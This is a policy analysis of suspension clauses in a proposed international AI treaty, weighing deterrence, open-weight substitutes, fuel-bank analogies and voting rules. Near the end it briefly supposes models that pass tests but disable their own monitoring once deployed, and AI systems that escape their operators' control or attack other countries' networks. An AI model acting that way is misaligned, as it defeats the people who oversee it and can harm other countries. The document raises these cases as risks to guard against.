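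Treaty proposals have given third-country siting little attention. Of the eight proposals whose measures Koopmanschap and Barten categorise, four include kill-switches for chips and three include licences that chips check offline, but they have no category for third-country siting. The closest category is gathering chips into monitored facilities, which only one proposal includes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let large data centres stay where they are, privately owned but supervised. That is easier to negotiate, but it leaves a suspended state in physical control of its machines.

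### What open-weight models can replace

A state that loses access to a hosted model loses only the advantage that model has over the best substitute the state can run. The obvious substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone may download.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That gap is close to the one between open and closed models, because the leading Chinese models were mostly open-weight and the leading American ones were closed.

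As an invented example of how much the lag matters, suppose that access to the best hosted model is worth 100 a year to a member and that the value of the best available model has been rising by 3 each month.

| Lag of the substitute | Value of the substitute | Loss from suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91 | 9 |
| 7 months | 79 | 21 |
| 12 months | 64 | 36 |
| No substitute | 0 | 100 |

Even with the longest of these lags, the state loses only about a third of the benefit. A member deciding whether to cheat would compare what it could gain with a loss of 9, 21 or 36, not the 100 that the treaty body expects it to lose.

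The loss could be larger, because Epoch AI's averages come from benchmark tests, and a model that scores almost as well may be less reliable in a ministry's daily work. Switching also takes time and staff. Above all, the state needs chips to run the substitute, and large open-weight models need a lot of them. A state that lost its share of pooled compute at the same time might have to rent computing from a firm outside the agreement, if one would serve it.

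If members of the agreement promised not to release the weights of their most capable models, open models would fall further behind closed ones, and suspending hosted access would become a stronger penalty. States with less advanced AI would notice that the rule also made them more dependent on that access. A country outside the agreement could undo the effect by releasing the weights of a good model, which nobody could withdraw afterwards.

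### The easier to revoke, the harder to rely on

In the mid-1970s Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and lent about $1 billion towards its construction. After the 1979 revolution the two countries disputed the contract, and Iran received no enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They may well have wanted their own plant anyway, but the dispute gave them an argument that was hard to rebut.

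Losing American fuel did India less damage, because it found another supplier. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply the Tarapur power station with fuel for 30 years. Congress tightened the export law in 1978, after India's nuclear test, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. The cut-off put some pressure on India, but India did not accept inspection of all its nuclear plants in return for American fuel.

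The same problem could develop in AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country's economy and public services rely on foreign models, the provider could threaten to withdraw those models unless the country adopts an unrelated policy.

Whether a government builds its own system in advance depends on how likely the cut-off is. Suppose again that a benefit is worth 10 a year. A home-built substitute would cost 2 a year to maintain and would supply 6 if the benefit disappeared. If p is the chance of losing the benefit in a given year while obeying the rules, the substitute pays for itself when

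p × 6 > 2,

that is, when p is more than one in three. Once the state has built the substitute, suspension costs it only 4 instead of 10. Unreliable supply can therefore destroy most of the penalty before anybody uses it. A cautious government would build at a lower risk than this, and the substitute may be worth having for reasons of prestige or military secrecy too.

Duplication also makes the agreement harder to police, because a member's work would move from a shared cluster, where the operator could see it, to a national data centre that inspectors have to find and monitor. This is the reverse of Miller's argument about reactors. Foreign supply restrains a government by making its work visible and giving it a lot to lose, but only while the government is willing to depend on that supply.

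### A fuel bank for computing

Nuclear suppliers have tried to solve this problem with a reserve. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a stock of reactor fuel if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan did so. The IAEA's Board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The fuel bank received its first uranium in October 2019, at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan.

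It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. A member can buy some if it meets these conditions:

- its supply has been interrupted, and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government;
- it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities;
- the agency has found no diversion of nuclear material there, and the Board is not considering any safeguards problem in the country.

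The buyer pays the market price in advance. The IAEA's director general decides whether a buyer meets the conditions, so a hostile majority on the Board cannot simply vote to refuse a sale. Some developing countries feared the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment plants, but under the rules, using the bank does not affect a country's right to build one.

The conditions lower the risk for a state that obeys the rules without helping one that breaks them. A treaty body needs both effects if it wants members to rely on a benefit and still fear losing it. But no government appears to have drawn on the bank, so nobody knows whether it would deliver in a crisis. There is also no good evidence that it has persuaded a state to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the bank existed. Uranium from the bank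 must also be made into fuel rods that fit the buyer's reactor, and the firm that stopped supplying may be the one that makes them.

An AI equivalent would have to guarantee both computing time and a model to run on it, because neither is much use alone. Holding spare chips would be expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prices 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in mid-2025. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million, twice the fuel bank's original budget. If they lasted five years, the reserve would lose more than $60 million in value each year. It would be cheaper to pay working data centres in several countries for the right to take over part of their capacity at short notice, as electricity networks do with standby power stations.

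Access to the model is harder to guarantee. A developer could deposit a copy of its weights with an independent operator, who would run the model for members in good standing if the developer or its government cut them off. Developers would worry about theft, and a government that cut off access might forbid the operator to use the copy. An open-weight model would avoid both problems, but members can already download one, so the guarantee would add only the computers to run it.

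The agency would also need a way to certify that a member was in good standing. The IAEA draws conclusions about its members' nuclear material every year from inspections and accounts of what they hold, but no body yet does this for AI. Stored uranium also stays usable for decades, while a deposited model could be out of date within a year. The leading states would therefore have to keep supplying new models to a reserve meant to protect other members from those states.

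## Whom would the loss of AI benefits deter?

A fuel bank for computing would mostly help lagging states, which depend on others for frontier models or chips. A leading state makes its own, so it loses less when other members shut it out.

A simple condition captures the difference. Let p be the chance that a violation leads to suspension, T the length of the suspension in years, and V the yearly value of the benefits. Let A be the yearly value of the substitute, the best replacement the state can find outside the agreement, and G what it gains by the violation. Violating does not pay when

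p × T × (V − A) > G.

The left side is the loss a government should expect. Members can suspend a violator only after inspectors discover the violation and enough governments agree to act, so p is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that governments then agree. If inspectors discover 80 per cent of violations and members suspend the violator in 62.5 per cent of those cases, p is 0.5.

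### The same penalty for three states

The figures in this table are invented. In each case p is 0.5, the suspension lasts five years and the benefits are worth 10 a year. The middle state has no frontier developer but has capable firms and several suppliers to choose from.

| State | Yearly value of substitute (A) | Yearly loss (V − A) | Expected loss | Gain from violating (G) | Does the threat deter it? |
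|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | 4 | 6 | 15 | 8 | Yes |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 7.5 | 7 | Barely |
| Leading | 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 40 | No |

Leading and lagging states would gain different things from breaking an agreement. A leading state that hides a training run may hope for a lasting advantage over its rivals. A lagging state could hardly build a frontier model even if nobody tried to stop it. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A lagging state would more likely break the rules on a smaller scale, for example by renting undeclared data centres to a foreign developer.

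The threat of suspension would deter the lagging state under a fairly wide range of assumptions. With the other figures unchanged, it works if the chance of suspension is above 27 per cent, or if the suspension lasts more than two years and eight months. Discounting later years at the 5 per cent rate that Downs and colleagues used lowers the expected loss from 15 to about 13, which is still enough. Deterrence would fail much more easily for the middle state. If a supplier outside the agreement offered it a better model and A rose from 7 to 8, its expected loss would fall to 5.

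To deter the leading state, V − A would have to exceed 16. The benefits are worth only 10, so the penalty would fail to deter it even if it had no substitute at all. At a loss of 1 a year, the suspension would have to last more than 80 years. The chance of suspension, p, would probably also be lower in practice, because organisations have often spared members with large economies or powerful allies. If p were 0.2, the leading state's expected loss would be 1.

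These figures assume that membership costs nothing. A net contributor (a member that puts more into the shared pool than it takes out) also saves its contribution if it stops paying while suspended. Suppose the leading state supplies chips and money worth 12 a year. For each year of suspension, it then loses 1 in benefits and saves 12, a net gain of 11. If breaking the rules carries a 50% chance of a five-year suspension, the state can expect to save 27.5, on top of what it gains from the violation itself. Any contribution above 1 would make suspension a net saving. Such a state would have joined because it wanted limits on its rivals, and would have contributed to the pool in exchange for them.

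Drafters can require suspended members to keep paying, as ECOWAS does. But Russia stopped paying the Council of Europe, and a treaty body cannot easily collect computing time from data centres inside the country it has suspended. The other members would also lose 12 a year, which gives them a reason to vote against suspension.

### Which states nuclear sanctions deterred

The best evidence that a threatened loss deters dependent states comes from American sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and the weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller finds that the threat then deterred states that depended heavily on the United States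 for trade and security from starting a weapons programme, and that only insulated, inward-looking governments still started one.

The governments that the United States did sanction had therefore expected sanctions and gone ahead anyway. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book *Stopping the Bomb*, reports that sanctions stopped a programme already under way in only 3 of 22 cases. In one of the reviews, Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by such cases to judging speed limits by the drivers who get tickets rather than by those who slow down.

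Fuhrmann also explains when sanctions can still work after a programme has begun. The government may not have expected sanctions, as in South Korea and Taiwan, which started their programmes before the laws of the 1970s. Or the sanctions may hurt more than the government expected, for example because many countries join in. Miller's analysis suggests that this happened to Iraq and, at least for a time, to Iran. A treaty body might likewise have some success with a violator that had underestimated p or overestimated its substitute.

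Miller's two requirements, a credible threat and a dependent target, correspond to p and V − A in the condition above. The evidence has three main weaknesses.

- Other things changed at the same time. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports in the mid-1970s, which also made weapons harder to build.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty could account for part of the effect. Miller found a similar pattern whether or not his statistical models took account of membership, but Fuhrmann thinks the treaty may still have made sanctions easier to justify.
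- The dependence was very large. It included trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

The last point matters most for AI. A government that relied on American soldiers for its survival stood to lose far more than any existing AI programme could take away, and the nuclear aid that the IAEA cut was smaller still. Miller's result supports the reasoning behind benefit suspension, but it does not show that shared computing time would be valuable enough for its loss to deter a government.

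The value of the benefits also depends on who else supplies them. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, argues that American policy worked partly because the Soviet Union held back its own allies too. An AI agreement would need similar cooperation between the United States and China. If one of them suspended the lagging state in the table and the other offered it nearly equivalent models, A might rise from 4 to 8. The expected loss would then fall from 15 to 5, which is less than the state would gain by violating the agreement.

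Miller considers inducements, meaning benefits offered in return for restraint, less effective than sanctions. Coe argues that they should work under the same conditions as sanctions if they are generous and credible. He thinks they failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. The same could happen with AI benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing schemes may be redundant if markets spread AI widely on their own. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of access to advanced models has been falling. Whatever a state can buy after suspension counts towards A, so a treaty body has to offer something better or cheaper than the market does.

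A threat also has to come with an assurance that complying governments will not be punished. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has weakened its own threats by punishing governments that had restrained their programmes. Iraq remained under sanctions after dismantling its unconventional weapons, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal.

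Unreliable benefits weaken the threat of suspension, as they do under a supply contract. If the lagging state has a 20 per cent chance of losing its benefits even if it complies, its expected loss from a violation falls from 15 to 9. With a 30 per cent chance, the expected loss falls to 6, which is less than the 8 it would gain by violating the agreement.

### Rivals who fear a race

Most published models of AI agreements involve two leading states, and in these models the main penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing too. The clearest such model is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie.

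1. If both states keep the agreement, each receives a value of 1.
2. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and an unrestricted race follows.
3. With probability D, the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great war or the loss of control over AI systems. Both states then receive 0.
4. Otherwise one state wins and receives W, while the loser receives 0. The state that cheated first wins with probability w.

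Cheating does not pay when

W × (1 − D) × w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10 per cent. They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think rapid detection could keep that chance closer to 50 per cent, because the other side would respond before the cheater had built a large lead.

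Other values give very different answers.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (D) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

A state in the last row would cheat even if it expected to lose more often than not. Aarne and Petrie accept that the result is sensitive to the value of winning, W, and note that W could lie between 2 and 10 for a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They also state that cheating is irrational, whatever the odds of winning, once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W. Their own condition puts this threshold at 1 − 1/W, which equals 1/W only when W is 2. If W is 1.5, the correct threshold is one in three.

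The model leaves out membership benefits. Suppose they raise the value of keeping the agreement from 1 to 1 + b, and a cheater loses all of b. If b is 0.1, the chance of winning needed to justify cheating rises from 74 to 81 per cent. If b is 0.01, it rises to about 75 per cent. So the benefits would noticeably deter cheating only if they were worth about a tenth of everything the state has at stake, including its security. Aarne and Petrie make a related suggestion for getting a leading state to join at all. Such a state might have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the lagging side could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader.

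A more realistic version would also give the loser of the race something, since most governments would presumably rather lose to a rival state than suffer a catastrophe. If the loser keeps 0.3, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 68 per cent. This complicates one argument for sharing AI benefits. Dennis and colleagues report that sharing could calm a race by making it less harmful to lose. Sharing might well reduce the fear that drives governments to race, but if the loser receives the benefits however it has behaved, a government also loses less when it cheats and fails.

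In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leader and a follower, each country can pause or advance its AI programme. Each ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst:

1. it advances and the rival does not respond;
2. both pause;
3. both advance;
4. it pauses while the rival advances.

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance, although both would prefer a joint pause. Suspending a leading state's benefits lets the other members keep to the limits, which looked like an advantage earlier. But a leading state that advances while its rivals pause gets its best outcome, minus the value of the lost benefits. Suspension deters it only if those benefits are worth more than what it gains by advancing alone instead of joining the pause. If its rivals respond by advancing, it ends up worse off than under the joint pause, even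 without suspension.

To keep the game small, the model also assumes that nobody can punish a country after a late breakout. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary violations, but it is a reasonable worry for a leading state that expects a decisive advantage, because suspension would come only after the advantage had made it unimportant.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about voluntary restraint. It also models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and calculates how bad the outcomes must be for each combination of choices to serve the states' own interests. If leaders believe that superintelligence could destroy them, a moratorium may be in their interest even without a promise of shared benefits. A treaty body might therefore influence leading states more by convincing them of the danger than by enlarging the pool.

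In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reaches a similar view of leading states without using a formal model. Finke imagines an agreement to limit training computation, signed by China and the members of NATO, who would have no technical means of switching off one another's chips. The great powers would have only minor material reasons to comply, and their main reason would be the damage to their reputation if they broke the agreement. That damage matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

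A leading state may also prefer to leave the agreement openly. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. The leading state in the table would lose only 1 a year by leaving, so the benefits would give it almost no reason to stay.

A close rival that gave up its own frontier programme would probably want protection against falling permanently behind, as well as benefits. Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader holds back its technology or shares it. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps its advantage but promises not to develop or deploy certain technologies that would threaten others, such as weapons that undermine their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer the sovereignty guarantee,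 while lagging states may press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, before they lose their bargaining power.

Withdrawing either guarantee would be a poor penalty. The leader could not take back technology it had already shared, and if it withdrew its promise, the rival would again have a strong reason to race.

### What a leading state could still lose

A leading state can build its own models, but it still depends on others for some things.

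| What it could lose | Who can withhold it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection data on its rivals | The treaty body | A leading state has its own intelligence services |
| Safety findings from shared research | The treaty body, if it runs the research | Everyone is safer if the violator has them |
| Chip-making equipment, materials and manufacturing | The governments of supplier states | Suppliers lose sales and risk retaliation |
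| Markets for its AI products | The governments of importing states | Importers lose access to good models |

Inspection data is probably the most valuable benefit the treaty body itself controls, since a leading state joins mainly to limit its rivals and wants proof that they are complying. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would explicitly support separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so each country could keep using its own satellites and informants after losing the official reports. The loss would matter more to a smaller member without such sources. Withholding the data from a leading state could also be dangerous, because a government that cannot see whether its rivals are complying has more reason to assume they are not.

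Withholding safety findings is an even weaker threat. The GovAI report's example of satellite tracking already suggests exempting them from suspension. A leading state would also not believe the threat because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, all states have an incentive to spread solutions to the problem of keeping AI under human control. The United States similarly shared information during the Cold War about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A violator can therefore expect to receive the most important findings anyway.

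Individual governments control the two stronger penalties. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. The United States relies on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories, and China refines most of the rare-earth metals that many high-technology industries need. A supplier that stopped exports could harm a leading state's AI industry more than the loss of any shared computing centre would. But the treaty body cannot order a government to stop exports unless the treaty gives it that power, and a supplier that relies on the violator for its defence is unlikely to do so on its own.

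*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes linking governments' trade policy to a treaty body's decisions. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than firms, for meeting common oversight standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering.

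Its most useful feature for deterring a leading state is an optional rule requiring members to write these bans into their own laws before they can be certified. A government that kept trading with a violator would then risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans, rather than to enforce them, as is usual.

The rule would raise p, because withdrawing certification would trigger trade bans without a new vote in each country. It would also raise V by adding trade to the benefits of membership. But members would have to accept the rule in advance, and it would be very hard to apply to a leading state whose models were already built into much of the world's software. Governments that would lose those models might prefer to keep the violator certified.

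### Middle powers and their coalitions

The governments that control these markets and suppliers are mostly middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some control over how companies use AI there. Such a state cannot regulate a model while a foreign company is building it, but it can decide whether the company may sell the model to domestic hospitals and banks.

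A single middle power could rarely deter a leading state, but a large coalition might. Suppose, again with invented figures, that trade with each of twenty middle powers is worth 0.8 a year to the leading state, and that all twenty close their markets to it during a suspension. Its yearly loss rises from 1 to 17 and its expected loss from 2.5 to 42.5, slightly more than its gain of 40. If two of the twenty keep trading, the expected loss falls to 38.5, which is too little to deter it. The two would probably also win business that the others had given up, which would tempt more countries to leave the coalition. The rule on certification would address this problem, since the two would lose their own certificates.

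Middle powers would also need a say in the decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council that would start with only the United States and China, to keep it flexible, and might add others that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. But two members cannot outvote each other, so the chance of suspending either would be close to zero. Giving the Netherlands or Japan a seat would make a vote to suspend the United States or China at least possible, and both countries have the kind of leverage the draft mentions.

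Aarne and Petrie describe a more ambitious arrangement, in which AI chips would lock down unless a small group of major states all signed regular software updates. A bloc of smaller states could collectively hold one of the signatures. By refusing to sign, the bloc could stop chips in the leading state's own data centres, so the leading state would depend on something that other members could withhold.

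Leading states would probably refuse. Aarne and Petrie themselves suggest letting fewer signatures extend an old update, which would take away most of the bloc's power. A state that can make its own chips could also gradually go back to making chips without the lock, although other states would have time to notice and respond.

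## What should an AI treaty's suspension clause say?

The wording of a suspension clause matters a great deal for lagging and middle states, because it affects how likely suspension is to follow a violation, how quickly it does so, and whether a government that returns to compliance can recover what it lost. But no wording can make a leading state depend on benefits it can supply for itself.

### What five proposals provide

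Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into rules, an institutional structure that settles disputes and penalises violators, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking. Their comparison of eight proposals covers only the technical mechanisms. Penalties have received less attention, and five proposals that touch on them leave different gaps.

The fullest procedure is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can:

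- require more monitoring or restrictions;
- require the violator to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware.

A Protective Action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or once the state that took the action decides that the threat is over. Oddly, the article on disputes sets no conditions for ending the milder penalties. Its list of penalties also omits loss of votes or offices. Most parties would have no vote to lose, since only Council members take decisions.

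Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which a network of AI safety institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. The proposal contains no penalty for a state that refuses, even though the same review cites research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. Scholefield and colleagues also consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives, but their treaty provisions do not make either depend on compliance.

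In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) aim to create a "pause button" for computing. A firm or state that moved chip components without declaring them could lose access to further components, and its chips could stop working if an authority declined to renew their licences. They describe these penalties much more specifically than the authority, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a looser arrangement among chip-producing states.

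The two certification schemes, Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, build the penalty into the conditions of access. A state without a certificate loses access to markets under the first and imports of advanced chips under the second.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the violator loses | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft | A finding that a party has violated the agreement | The United States and China, by consensus | Hardware, freedom from closer monitoring, possibly trade | Stated only for Protective Actions |
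| Conditional safety treaty | Unacceptable risk from a model | AI safety institutes | Permission to continue developing the model | Not stated |
| Compute pause button | Undeclared transfers, mismatched inventories, or high risk when a licence expires | A regulator or treaty body | Components, export privileges, working chips | A new licence |
| Jurisdictional certification | Failure to meet oversight standards | International AI Organization | Markets, and possibly chip imports | A new certificate |
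| Secure Chips Agreement | No certified regulation of advanced AI | International AI Agency | Imports of advanced chips | A new certificate |

Certification comes closest to supplying a trigger, a deciding body and a way to be reinstated, because a state can regain a certificate by meeting the standard it failed. It suits slow-moving problems such as a weak regulator. A hidden training run needs a faster procedure, and the superintelligence draft's deadlines of hours and days are a good starting point.

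### Should suspension be automatic?

A UN member that falls two years behind on its dues automatically loses its vote. The main advantage of an automatic penalty is that friendly governments cannot protect the violator. In the earlier hypothetical three-state example, if suspension followed every discovered violation, a violator's chance of being suspended would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. The middle state's expected loss would then rise from 7.5 to 12, well above the 7 it could gain by cheating.

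The argument for requiring a vote before suspending a member is that evidence can mislead. Suppose an agreement has 40 members and one of them cheats in a given year. An alarm based on electricity records flags a cheater 80 per cent of the time and an honest member 5 per cent of the time. On average, it will produce 0.8 correct alerts and 1.95 false ones a year, so about 70 per cent of automatic suspensions would hit honest states. Governments would be unlikely to accept that. A forged document could also cause a wrongful suspension.

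Drafters can keep most of the benefit of automatic suspension by limiting it to cases where a government fails to do something within its control, such as filing a declaration, answering a letter or admitting inspectors. An honest government can nearly always do these things in time. Whether a computing centre trained a forbidden model is a matter of judgement and should go to a vote. The weak point of this approach is that a government may refuse inspectors because the site holds military secrets. The superintelligence draft reduces this problem by barring inspectors from passing on anything that isn't relevant to the agreement.

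### Who votes, and by what majority?

The superintelligence draft does not require an accused member of its two-member Executive Council to stand aside, so the United States or China could block even the inspection that might lead to a finding against it. The drafters accept this because an agreement without both countries would be worthless, and neither is likely to join a body that could outvote it.

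Recusal, meaning that the accused member does not vote, is the usual remedy. But in a council of two it would leave the accused state's main rival as the only judge. Recusal makes sense only in a larger council, and even there the size of the required majority matters. In a council of fifteen, with five members close to Washington, five close to Beijing and five uncommitted, fourteen could vote if a member close to Beijing were accused and recused itself.

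- A two-thirds majority requires ten votes, so Washington's five would need every uncommitted member.
- A simple majority requires eight, so they would need three.
- If two uncommitted members abstain and only votes cast count, two-thirds of twelve is eight, and three uncommitted members are again enough.

A low voting threshold makes suspension more likely, but also makes it easier to use against an unpopular state that has done little wrong. Trager and colleagues want the board of the organisation they propose to include frontier states, other states, technical experts and civil society, partly to prevent the organisation from being used for political ends outside its mandate. Drafters could also set a higher threshold for decisions that would do more harm if mistaken. An inspection inconveniences an innocent state for a few days, so a simple majority seems enough to order one. Full suspension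 could require two-thirds.

Funding complicates the vote because a penalized member may stop paying its contributions. In the superintelligence draft, Executive Council members pay the whole regular budget. If the two founders paid equal shares and one stopped paying, the inspectors would lose half their funds when they were needed most. Requiring each year's contributions in advance would at least give the other members time to replace the money.

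### One step or a ladder?

A single penalty that removes all benefits at once is simple, and a violator knows in advance what it will lose. But it leaves the treaty body with nothing further to threaten, and members may hesitate to impose it for a late report. A graduated penalty starts with a small loss and adds others if the violation continues, so a government that violates the treaty because it lacks staff can correct the problem before it loses much.

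Trager and colleagues partly model their organisation on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The Task Force keeps a "grey list" of countries with weaknesses, and each country agrees to a plan to correct them. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and came off after completing its plan. A much shorter black list is for the most serious cases, and members must take stronger measures against those countries.

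The objection to using such a ladder of penalties for AI is that it is too slow. A government that intends to cheat will use each step to gain time and give way only at the last one, if at all. This objection is much weaker if the treaty body can start higher on the ladder for a serious violation. For example, a member might lose its next chip delivery for a late declaration, but would immediately lose access to all shared computing for refusing an inspection.

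A ladder would also fill a gap in the superintelligence draft. Under that draft, a state should try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before resorting to force, but all of these come from outside the agreement. Suspending benefits would give the treaty body a penalty of its own to use before the situation became that dangerous.

### How do the rights return?

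If a suspension lasts a fixed term, such as two years, the member knows when it will return without a vote, and nobody can prolong the penalty out of spite. But the member can wait out the term and return with its hidden data centre still running. A reinstatement condition gives the government a reason to correct the violation sooner. However, other members can then argue about whether the government has done enough, and the Syrian case showed that they may settle for less than they first demanded.

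After a prohibited training run, a government can delete the model's weights or place them under seal. But inspectors can check only the machines they know about, so they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. If the clause required such proof before restoring benefits, the government could not meet the condition and would have no reason to try. It would be better to require steps that inspectors can observe, and to inspect more often for a year or two after the benefits return.

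Under a rule like the OAS's, a hostile minority can keep a member out after it has complied. If the chief inspector's certificate of compliance took effect unless a large majority voted to reject it, the hostile governments would have to win over that many members to keep the member out. The certificate would then largely decide the outcome, so members would need to trust the person who signs it.

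### Medical and humanitarian uses

A penalty that closes cancer clinics harms patients who had no part in hiding a training run, and it may turn public anger on the treaty body. The IAEA spared medical aid when it penalised North Korea, and its later cuts to Iran's aid spared medicine and farming. There are equally good reasons for an AI agreement to keep diagnostic models, disaster warnings and similar services running.

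The same chips can run hospital software or train a forbidden model. Suppose a suspended member runs hospital software on 300 of its own H100 chips, and the exemption lets it use pooled compute for medical work without limit. It could move the hospital software to the pool and use its own chips for training. Those 300 chips would reach the superintelligence draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 78 days, assuming they run at the speed given in the draft and spend half their time on useful calculation.

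Two restrictions would prevent most of this. The exemption could cover finished services, such as a hosted model that reads medical scans, but not general computing time. It could also limit use to what the member's hospitals used in the year before the violation. The draft already allows exceptions for medical technology, but they apply to its limits on training, and exempting training is much riskier than exempting a hosted service.

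### Should a violator still receive safety research and warnings?

A government that breaks an AI agreement is probably taking more risks than the other parties. Suppose researchers in the shared programme discover that models of a certain kind behave well in tests but disable their own monitoring once deployed. If the treaty body withholds this finding from a violator that is about to deploy such a model, the penalty could contribute to an accident that harms the states that imposed it.

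The case for never suspending this information is strongest for incident warnings. A model that escapes its operators' control, or an AI system that attacks other countries' networks, can do damage across borders within hours. A suspended government that no longer receives warnings also has less reason to send its own. Scholefield and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report incidents of harm. Such a rule would be most useful in the country that other members trust least.

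Similarly, the superintelligence draft lets the head of its technical body share detailed information about models with the parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The technical body must also pass everything it learns about compliance to the United States and China without filtering it, so the draft rules out withholding inspection data from those two countries as a penalty.

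Inspection duties belong in the same group, since members need inspections to learn whether the violation has ended. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which take place at short notice at a suspected site. If suspension released the violator from its inspection duties, the other members would have to rely on spies and satellites, and fear might push them to use force.

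The most obvious of three serious objections is that so many exemptions leave little to suspend. How much they leave depends on the state. Using the earlier invented figures, suppose that exempting safety findings, warnings and medical services reduces the yearly loss from suspension from 6 to 4.5 for the lagging state, from 3 to 2 for the middle state and from 1 to 0.6 for the leading state. Suspension again lasts five years.

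| State | Yearly loss after exemptions | Expected loss if the chance of suspension is 50% | Expected loss if it is 80% | Gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging | 4.5 | 11.25 | 18 | 8 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Leading | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 40 |

With or without the exemptions, the penalty deters the lagging state but not the leading one. The exemptions do cut the middle state's expected loss from 7.5 to 5, which is below its gain of 7, so the penalty no longer deters it. Raising the chance of suspension to 80 per cent restores deterrence. A drafter who wants generous exemptions should therefore also want the automatic trigger.

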